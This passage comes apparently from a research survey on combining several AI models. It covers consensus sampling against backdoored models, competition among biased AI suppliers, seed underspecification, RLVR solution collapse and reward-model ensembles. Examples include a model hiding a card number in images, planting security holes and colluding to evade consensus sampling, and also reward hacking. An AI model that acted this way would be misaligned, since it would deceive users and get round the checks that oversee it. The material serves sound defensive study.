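Several members can last if each does better when it is rare. Suppose one type's fitness is 2.2 minus its share of the population, and another's is 2 minus its own share. When the first type has 60% of the population, both have a fitness of 1.6 and the shares stop changing. If the first type grows beyond 60%, the second reproduces faster and the first type's share falls back. Harper shows that a mixture of this kind is stable exactly when the relative entropy of a nearby population from the mixture keeps falling.

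Ordinary accuracy scores lack this property because a correct forecast scores the same no matter how many members made it. A designer could add it by giving more credit for correct answers that most other members missed. The credit has to depend on being right as well as different, or the system will keep members merely for disagreeing.

A changing environment also does little to protect variety under the multiplicative rule, even though different members do best at different times. Suppose models A and B have judged 500 borrowers and A has its expected lead of 49,000 to 1. The true repayment rate then falls to 0.6, which makes B exactly right. B gains about 0.0226 nats on A each round, so it needs roughly 480 more borrowers to draw level, and for most of that time the bank relies on the wrong model.

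If the repayment rate kept alternating between 0.7 and 0.6 in spells of equal length, the two models' gains would almost cancel. Even then, random variation would typically move the log ratio by about 20 nats over 10,000 borrowers, enough to leave one model with almost no weight. Designers therefore have good reason to keep members in reserve when conditions change, but the multiplicative rule will not do so by itself.

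### A floor on influence

The most direct remedy is to stop any weight from falling too far. Under the fixed-share rule, the system first makes the usual multiplicative update and then redistributes a small part of the total equally:

w(next) = (1 − α) w′ + α/n

Here n is the number of members and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that the system redistributes. No member's weight can fall below α/n. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) explains that α = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian weighting, while α = 1 gives a fixed mixture that ignores past performance. Adjusting α therefore moves the system between selecting a winner and never selecting.

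Mutation is the biological counterpart. It turns some offspring of common types into rarer ones. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız (2017) showed that selection with mutation is equivalent to Bayesian prediction when the hidden truth can switch between states. Old evidence often loses influence quickly in such a process, so Akyıldız compares it more to tracking a moving target than to learning a fixed fact. Load balancing also sets a minimum on influence, by making the router in a mixture of experts keep using all the experts.

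The protection has a cost in regret. Robinson and Herbster give the standard bounds. Ordinary exponential weights have a regret of at most c ln n against the best single member, where c depends on how the system measures loss. Fixed share competes with a harder standard, the best sequence of members with k switches over T rounds. With α set to suit k, its regret is at most

c[(k + 1) ln n + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k]

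For five models, 1,000 rounds, four switches and c = 1, the fixed-share bound is about 34 nats, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary bound. The fixed-share guarantee is therefore better only if the best sequence beats the best single model by more than about 33 nats, or 0.033 a round. Switching between forecasts as close as 0.7 and 0.6 would gain less than that. Koolen and de Rooij describe two practical drawbacks. The designer has to choose α in advance, and a poor choice adds a penalty that grows in proportion to time. Regret also keeps growing after the switches have stopped.

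A floor chosen for accuracy may also be too low to preserve real influence. In the example, the best α is 0.004, which guarantees each model a weight of only 0.0008. A model with that weight can recover if conditions change, but until then it has almost no effect on decisions. Easley and colleagues propose an even weaker floor, which adds 1/t² to each weight in round t before rescaling. It keeps regret constant if nothing changes and lets it grow only logarithmically if there are a few changes. By round 1,000, it adds only 0.000001 to each weight. Keeping every model influential would take a higher floor. Guaranteeing each of five models a weight of 5%, for example, would take an α of 0.25.

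Robinson and Herbster describe another version that sets a minimum for each weight, then chooses the weights closest to the ordinary update that meet those minimums. The minimums can differ, so members that did well in the past can have higher ones and regain weight more quickly. This version also suits investment portfolios and other uses where every change of weight costs money.

### Caution, untested cases and newcomers

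Under the Kelly rule, a trader bets all its wealth, dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Under fractional Kelly betting, it bets only part of its wealth this way and keeps the rest in cash. In the market described earlier, holding cash has the same effect as spreading money over all outcomes in proportion to their prices, since that bet always returns exactly what it costs. A trader that bets half its wealth therefore does as well as one that bets everything using a forecast halfway between the first trader's forecast and the market price.

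If model A, which is right, holds almost all the money, the price is close to 0.7 and B in effect forecasts 0.65. B then loses ground at 0.0056 nats a round instead of 0.0216, so cautious betting only delays B's elimination. When B and C trade without A, both survive, although full Kelly betting would have eliminated C. If B holds almost all the money, the price is close to 0.6 and C in effect forecasts 0.7, which is right, so C gains on B. If C becomes dominant, B in effect forecasts 0.7 and gains on C. Cautious betting can therefore preserve a useful mixture of wrong models, but it slows learning when one model is right.

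Incomplete markets protect members in a less useful way. If traders cannot bet on a question, a trader with wrong beliefs about it loses nothing. Similarly, two models that do equally well on every test case keep the same ratio of weights, however differently they would treat other cases. This preserves variety, but any fault that the tests do not cover also goes unpenalized, including one that a misaligned component is hiding.

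New traders can sustain disagreement indefinitely. Bouchaud and Farmer model people who bet on a public signal whose probability equals the population's average belief. When they simulated 500,000 people who live forever and start with random beliefs, almost all disagreement vanished within 75 rounds. In the main version of the model, newcomers with random beliefs occasionally replace existing people, and disagreement never ends. But influence remains very unequal. People who make bold bets and happen to win become so rich that prices mostly reflect their beliefs and don't reveal the true probability. Similarly, a developer who keeps adding new models could end up with a system that contains many opinions, only a few of which affect its output.

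### What persistence costs

A designer who wants several useful members to stay influential cannot rely on chance, change or gaps in testing. The designer has to build in a safeguard, such as a substantial floor on each member's influence, a reward for being right when others are wrong, or a limit on how quickly success compounds.

Keeping a second model can reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose the bank gives model B a weight of 5% and model A, which is right, a weight of 95%. The blend forecasts 0.695 for each borrower, and the extra loss is about 0.06 nats per 1,000 borrowers. If the second model instead forecast 0.1 for every borrower, the blend would forecast 0.67 and the extra loss would be about 2 nats per 1,000, some 35 times as much. Whatever the second model forecasts, the extra loss cannot exceed −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats per borrower, because A still supplies 95% of the blend.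 This limit applies to averaged forecasts and log loss, and does not cover a component that can take harmful actions on its own.

The floor also adds to the system's losses for as long as it stays in place, whereas the losses from finding the best member level off. A floor prevents the update rule from removing a member, however badly it performs, so someone has to find bad members another way and remove them.

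## What can be proved when some members are bad

Bad members can be very hard to find. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out that a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary picture, or a security hole in a long program, so well that inspecting the output will not reliably expose it. Their method leaves the bad models in place and limits what they can do. Other researchers assume a worse case, in which every supplier has the wrong aims, and rely on competition among the suppliers.

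### Averaging and selection both fail

Suppose a bank uses five models to write software. Four of them leave a security hole in 1 program in 1,000, and the fifth does so every time. For models that write text or code, the simplest kind of averaging is a uniform mixture, which picks a model at random for each request. Its risk (the chance of an unsafe output) is (4 × 0.001 + 1)/5, or about 0.2. Nearly all of this risk comes from the fifth model, so making the other four perfect would hardly lower it.

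Selecting one model by a test can be worse still. If the test misses the holes and the fifth model writes the most polished code, the bank will choose that model, and every program will have a hole. Kalai and colleagues give an example from cryptography, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They say it looked like the best design when the US standards agency NIST adopted it. Years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had given it a backdoor, or secret way in.

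### From the median to consensus sampling

One extreme number can move a mean a long way but has much less effect on a median. Kalai and colleagues apply this idea to probabilities. Every model has some probability of writing any given program. For each program, we can take the median of the five models' probabilities, then rescale the medians to sum to 1. A program that only the bad model is likely to write gets a low median, however high that model's probability of writing it.

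The protection depends on how much the safe models have in common. Their overlap is

Δ = Σ_y minᵢ pᵢ(y)

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that safe model i writes output y. The overlap is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if there is no output that all of them might write. If most of the models are safe, the risk of the median distribution is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by Δ. The reason is that a safe majority keeps each median between the lowest and highest safe probabilities. The medians of the unsafe outputs therefore add up to no more than the safe models' total risk, and the medians of all outputs add up to at least Δ. With an overlap of 0.5, the bank's risk would be at most 0.004/0.5, or 0.008.

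Nobody knows an efficient way to draw outputs from the median distribution, so Kalai and colleagues designed a practical substitute called consensus sampling. The user chooses s, the number of models to treat as safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. With k models, each attempt works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a model at random, and that model writes an output.
2. All k models compute the probability that they would have written it.
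3. The algorithm divides the mean of the s lowest probabilities by the mean of all k, and returns the output with a probability equal to this ratio.

If it rejects the output, it tries again, and abstains after R rejections. The next table shows the ratio for three programs, using invented probabilities and s = 4.

| Program | Five models' probabilities | Mean of four lowest | Mean of all five | Chance of acceptance |
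|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary solution | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 94% |
| One with a planted hole | 0.0001 four times, 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 0.1% |
| A brilliant solution that one good model finds | 0.2, 0.0001 four times | 0.0001 | 0.0401 | 0.25% |

The algorithm penalizes the brilliant program almost as much as the planted one. Kalai and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable because a lone "genius" could be the malicious model.

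### Why the bound holds

The chance of drawing a particular program is the mean of all five probabilities. The chance of accepting it is the mean of the four lowest divided by the mean of all five. The chance that one attempt returns the program is the product of these two, which is the mean of the four lowest. If the bad model raises its own probability for a planted program, the algorithm draws that program more often but accepts it less often, and the two effects cancel.

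The mean of the s lowest probabilities cannot exceed the mean for any particular group of s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that one attempt returns something unsafe with a probability no greater than the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R attempts, so

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

With s = 4 and R = 10, the bank's risk is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, about a twentieth of the mixture's. This bound does not require anyone to identify the bad model. It also does not require a definition of "unsafe", because it holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs.

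The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one attempt returns anything. If Z is 0.3 and R is 10, the bank gets no program for 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of its requests. Knowing Z also tightens the risk bound. R affects how often the algorithm returns a program but not which programs it tends to return, so at most 0.001/0.3, or 1 in 300, of the programs it returns are unsafe, however many attempts the bank allows. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on both the worst-case risk and the abstention rate for the same set of models.

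A similar argument limits how much secret information a bad model can pass on. Suppose the safe models alone write ten outputs. The bad model's entire influence is then equivalent to choosing which of the ten, if any, the algorithm returns. That choice has 11 possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image requests. Two sources were ordinary copies of an image model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. A mixture would return one of these pictures a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the two good sources were identical and the bad source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made that picture stand out.

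### When the guarantee is weak

The user has to guess how many models are safe. If two of the bank's five models always leave a hole and the bank still sets s = 4, the four safest include a bad one. Their average risk is then about 0.25, and ten times that exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Setting s = 3 restores the bound of 0.01 but leads to more rejections. If half or more of the models are bad, a low enough s still limits the risk, but the bad models can make the algorithm abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the good ones would write.

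The safe models' own risk also has to be well below 1/R. Consensus sampling therefore suits rare and serious faults better than common mistakes. If good models misjudged 20% of loan applications, the bound for ten attempts would be 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2. The guaranteed limit on abstention after R attempts is then 0.9^R, so the user needs 44 attempts to bring it below 1%, and the risk bound rises to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Real overlaps may be far smaller, because harmless differences in punctuation or phrasing can add up over a long text until two good models have almost no chance of writing the same thing. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, less capable model write the final text while larger models supply hints and check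 the result, but they leave this mostly to future work. The method also needs every model to report the probability of any given output, which many commercial services do not allow.

The limits on risk and leakage apply to each request separately. A 20-digit card number contains about 67 bits, so with a limit of 3.5 bits per request, the guarantee does not rule out leaking the whole number over 20 requests.

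### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes "reliable consensus sampling", which never abstains. It makes the same R attempts but records the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it shortlists up to s outputs with the highest acceptance ratios. It then scores each one by adding up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models give it, and returns the output with the highest score. With the bank's five models and s = 4, it returns the shortlisted program that gets the highest probability from any single model.

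The paper gives the risk bound

R·μ + (1 − Z)^R·ρ

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the extra step returns something unsafe. In the bank's case this is 0.01 + 0.028ρ, so the risk is at most 0.038 even if the extra step always fails. But if Z were 0.01, the algorithm would reach the extra step for 90% of requests, and the bound would depend almost entirely on ρ, which the paper does not limit. The paper treats this second term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows, but the first term grows with R.

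The extra step could even favour the bad model. When overlap is low, every candidate has a low ratio, so a planted program may reach the shortlist. It would then probably win, because the bad model gives it such a high probability.

The paper compares the two methods in simulations, using the output probabilities of three openly available Qwen models and artificial unsafe models. Its main measure is the "safe rate", the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model. This averaged 77% for the new method and 13% for the old one, but it counts every abstention as a failure. Subtraction gives the share of runs that ended with an answer from an unsafe model:

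| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

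The new method gave far more answers, and a larger share of them came from safe models. But it returned answers from unsafe models 1.6 to 2.2 times as often as the original method did. A user who would much rather have no program than one with a security hole might reasonably prefer the original. The figures show only which kind of model an answer came from, and an unsafe model can still write a harmless answer.

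In the collusion setting, the unsafe models gave very low probabilities to ordinary outputs, so consensus sampling rejected those outputs. The original risk bound still holds under this attack, but the system answers less often and a larger share of its answers may be unsafe.

The paper also proposes a way to remove bad members. If people later find that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models this rule identified were unsafe. The rule can only help with faults that people eventually discover.

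### Competition among biased suppliers

Consensus sampling is of little use if no model is good. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user whose suppliers all have aims of their own. In one example, a doctor consults AI models built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also profits when the doctor prescribes its own drug.

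Suppose that, for one patient, drug A is worth 0.7 to the doctor and drug B is worth 0.5. Each company shares these values but adds 0.3 for its own drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Company A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Company B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Company B would rather the doctor prescribed the worse drug. But the companies' average exceeds the doctor's values by 0.15 for both drugs, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor does. Collina and colleagues' main assumption generalises this. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and summing to 1, and a constant c such that

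|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here u is the user's utility function, Uᵢ is supplier i's, and ε is the largest error. In geometric terms, the user's utility function lies close to the convex hull of the suppliers', which is the set of all their weighted averages, after a shift by c. In the example, both weights are 0.5, c is −0.15 and ε is 0.

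Nobody has to know the weights. Some weights can be zero, so the condition still holds if another supplier with hostile aims joins.

### Three theorems

The suppliers first commit to their models, and the user then chooses the best available response. Collina and colleagues examine the equilibria of this game, where no supplier would gain if it alone changed its model. They compare the user's utility with what one perfectly aligned model would provide.

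In their first theorem, the user consults all the models. If an aligned model could teach the user the best action, for example by revealing everything it knew, then the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at least what the aligned model would provide, minus 2ε.

The second theorem requires less of the aligned model, which only has to teach the user roughly how good each action is. In return, the user must report honest estimates in every round and then choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated value). The loss from sometimes choosing a worse action is at most ln(number of actions)/λ. Errors in the estimates cause further losses, which the proof guarantees are small only when the conversation is very long. With ten possible drugs, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds to guarantee estimates within 0.1 with 99% probability, even under a helpful assumption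 about how the user's and suppliers' information overlaps. The theorem therefore mainly shows what is possible in principle.

In the third theorem, the user tests all the models and uses only the one that gives the best results. The guarantee is again the aligned model's utility minus 2ε, and it no longer depends on what the user could learn from an aligned model.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the user ends up more than 2ε worse off than with the aligned model. Any supplier could then offer the aligned model, and the user would switch to it. In an equilibrium no supplier gains by doing so, so every supplier likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The same is true of any weighted average of their utilities. But one such average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from a constant, so the user can gain at most 2ε from the aligned outcome, which contradicts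 the assumption. In the doctor's case, if the best available model led to drug B, company A could offer an honest model, win the doctor over and raise its utility from 0.5 to 1.

The system in this theorem has an effective number by influence of 1, because a single model makes every decision. Its protection comes from competition among the suppliers, including those whose models the doctor does not use. Winner-take-all selection can therefore work well when candidates must compete to be chosen and at least one of them would gain by offering something better. A bank that picks the best of five fixed models does not get this protection.

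Collina and colleagues' theorem assumes that users correctly judge how well they would do with each model, so it does not cover a supplier that can hide a fault from the user's test. Consensus sampling was designed for this kind of fault. The theorem also describes only a single round of competition. If a doctor signs a permanent contract, the rivals may be gone by the time the supplier changes its model.

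### What happens without rivalry

Collecting advice from several biased sources is not enough. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, but their utilities add up exactly to the judge's, so the main condition holds.

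Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones in the same way, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and so willing to acquit. The judge's average utility is 5/3, compared with 2 for always being right. Convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer would also give 5/3, so the advice does not help the judge.

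A single biased adviser can be unhelpful. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who has to guess several yes-or-no facts and an AI that has the answers but aims to maximize the number of "yes" guesses. When the AI chooses its messages to serve that aim, the user's expected number of correct guesses is at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. If the facts are independent of one another, the user gains nothing.

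Competition can also weaken when AI systems endanger everyone at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which prices discourage AI agents from diverting computing power to their own ends. But as the risk of a common loss grows in the model, useful work becomes less rewarding and diversion relatively more attractive.

### Testing the convex-hull condition

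Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted combinations of models match people's preferences better than any single model. For the ETHICS dataset, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user. They rephrased the prompt in 100 ways to create imperfect advisers. The best combination with non-negative weights had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was the average rating that real people gave each film. There, the best combination reduced squared error by about 75%, or 71% when the weights had to sum to 1. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser.

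Another experiment used OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with answers from real people and nine language models. Combinations of models again matched individual people better than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew.

These results support the idea behind the condition but do not establish the guarantee. The researchers measured average error, while ε in the theorems is the largest error over all actions and states. In addition, the ETHICS and MovieLens advisers were the same model with different prompts, not products of companies with competing interests.

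A separate simulation tested the competition itself, with up to six suppliers and only a few possible actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and often did better. In most cases, adding a second supplier brought a significant gain.

### Users who want different things

All three theorems assume a single user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users with different preferences. If suppliers can offer each user a different model, a similar guarantee holds for every user. Only some suppliers have to satisfy the condition, so others with arbitrary aims can join the market without harming anyone.

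If each supplier has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. In one example, two suppliers both know a fact that two users need. Each supplier would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Since any message would reach both users, neither supplier reveals the fact, and neither would gain by revealing it first. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have this problem because every user gets the same one. Personalization solves it in theory, but requires suppliers to know who their users are.

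### A bias that every member shares

Neither approach works against a fault that all the models have. Suppose each of the bank's five models learned the same insecure way of storing passwords and uses it in 30% of programs. The average risk of the four safest is 0.3, so the bound for ten attempts is 3. Consensus sampling would also accept these programs readily, because it selects for agreement between the models. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models from different companies.

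The doctor has the same problem if both companies gain from drug B, perhaps because they own it jointly. Each company then values drug A at 0.7 and drug B at 0.8, and so does every weighted average of the companies' values. The constant c cannot correct this, because it changes the values of both drugs by the same amount. The smallest possible ε is 0.15, so the theorem limits the doctor's loss only to 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 difference in value between the drugs. Both companies are content for the doctor to prescribe the worse drug, and neither has a reason to offer a better model.

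Adding suppliers helps only if their biases differ. Collina and colleagues consider suppliers that all aim to serve the user but make independent errors that average out to zero. By their formula, with ten actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 such suppliers would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer companies build leading models, and if those companies' errors have a common part, adding more suppliers will not average it away.

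## Experiments on choosing one solution from many

A bank that tests its five models on past loans often cannot tell which one is best. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same settings except for the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters.

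On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. Ordinary test scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated images, so a developer who kept the top scorer would have been choosing almost at random with respect to pixelation.

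Poor training data alone would not explain this, because it should have given all 50 copies the same weakness. Each copy's weaknesses depended on the seed because the data did not determine them.

The same thing happened with BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well. But the correlation between the models' associations of particular jobs with men or women and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

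Results from later work on language models are less clear. *PolyPythias* (2025) found that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds in fifty pretraining runs, with two exceptions. Bias scores varied a lot, which the paper attributes more to unreliable tests than to real differences. Safety can still depend on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small models five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in the models' answers added to the gap.

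Keeping several copies makes such differences visible. Pairs of the ResNet copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Part of the increase comes from the copies making more mistakes, but a system could still be set to abstain when disagreement reaches this level.

### How reinforcement learning narrows a model

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an overseer might sample one model repeatedly instead of consulting several models. Reinforcement learning often makes this less useful. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

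d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain why this favours one solution. Every correct answer earns the same reward, but a method that the model already prefers appears more often, so training reinforces it more often. This is the same compounding that concentrates weight under the multiplicative update rule. With eight answers per problem, a method that the model uses 1% of the time will be missing from 92% of batches, and training on those batches does nothing to preserve it.

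One benchmark consists of problems that each have several correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two connected points match. Its measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, 1 − Σq², where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. The effective number of solutions is 1/Σq², the same formula as for the effective number by influence. Training reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons on a small Qwen model. In the worst case, the number of Python problems the model could solve in more than one way fell from 73 to 22.

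Seven leading models averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions on problems that had up to 355 solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 colouring problems on every attempt, but its eight attempts at each one produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Without versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, the test cannot show how much of this lack of variety came from that stage.

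Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, investigated where variety is lost. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

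Most of the change occurred at the first move. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a solution, the trained model completed that kind of solution 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8%. It could still carry out many of these solutions but had stopped starting them. An overseer who only sampled its answers would therefore underestimate what it could do.

Similar outputs can also hide ambiguity in a request. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models deliberately vague tasks. On one set, all ten programs written for a task behaved the same way in 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and test. A developer who took agreement as a sign of a clear request would have missed the ambiguity in those tasks.

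### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers often measure the breadth of a model's abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% while average pass@256 falls to 50%.

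In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt but did worse when given many. This held across several model families and types of task. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read answers to difficult questions, and they found at least one valid line of reasoning for most of the questions the base models had solved. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable at using abilities they already had.

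Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while more problems became unsolvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight of its latest attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

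Their explanation is that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts probably has a success probability of about 1/8, at which pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it continues to narrow the range of the model's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore give most weight to problems that the model has not yet solved and leave out those it solves often. They added this weighting to a method that already learns more from failures than from successes. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in percent.

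| Test | Base model | 20 epochs | 5 epochs | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Stopping after five epochs (passes through the training problems) preserved most of the gain in pass@1 and recovered much of the lost breadth on the middle two tests. The large improvement on AIME is a difference of only three of the test's 30 problems.

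The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail every time in 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Training that seems to add an ability might therefore only make a rare success more common. But *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that improving existing skills can make long solutions possible in practice. If a solution needs ten steps, raising the model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of success from about 11% to about 60%.

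Models' internal features give some evidence that training adds abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training struggles to add abilities because it has no successful reasoning to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. If so, the order and difficulty of the training problems affect whether a model gains new abilities.

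*What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports a loss of breadth, in a small experiment that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper presents this as decisive evidence that training only sharpens a model, but a net loss of solved problems also fits Chen and colleagues' account, in which gains can occur alongside larger losses.

### Preserving alternatives during training

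d'Aliberti and colleagues' method saves one example of each correct solution the first time the model finds it, then keeps training on all the saved examples equally. Even solutions the model rarely produces therefore keep a minimum influence on training. On the smallest model, the method raised pass@8 by 90% compared with a standard method and gave 1.9 times as many effective solutions. When the researchers removed an option from a task, such as a colour or an ingredient, models trained this way were more likely to have another valid answer available. The method can only save solutions that the model finds, and the experiments used models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

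Other methods act before or after reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) first trains models for variety. On code, ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning lowered pass@64 in all four comparisons, while models prepared with PRISM improved in three and fell slightly in one. Zhou and Li blended some layers of a trained model with those from an early checkpoint, which raised its coverage of Countdown solutions by 37% without reducing pass@1. From 11.1%, a 37% rise would bring coverage to only about 15%, well below the early peak.

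Using several separately built models can provide variety that a single model lacks. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settled on different answers, so combining responses from two models covered more solutions than using either model alone.

### One reward model or several

Selection also happens when no program can check the answers. Developers then train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. After some point, the score may keep rising while real quality falls, because training favours answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

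Reward models are also underspecified. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein showed that reward models with similar test results can give very different scores to a trained model's answers. Even generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score tends to select answers on which reward models disagree.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models:

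- the mean score
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

The next table applies these rules to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| One that fools one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 16 | 6.4 | 4 | −5.1 |
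| One that fools all five | 9, 9, 8, 9, 10 | 9.0 | 8 | 8.8 |

The mean wrongly ranks the second answer above the sound one, while the other two rules order them correctly. All three rules rank the third answer highest.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, varying only the random seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but the mean did not when some preferences were reversed. All three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean data and up to about 75% with reversed preferences. To prevent overoptimisation in full reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the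 original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

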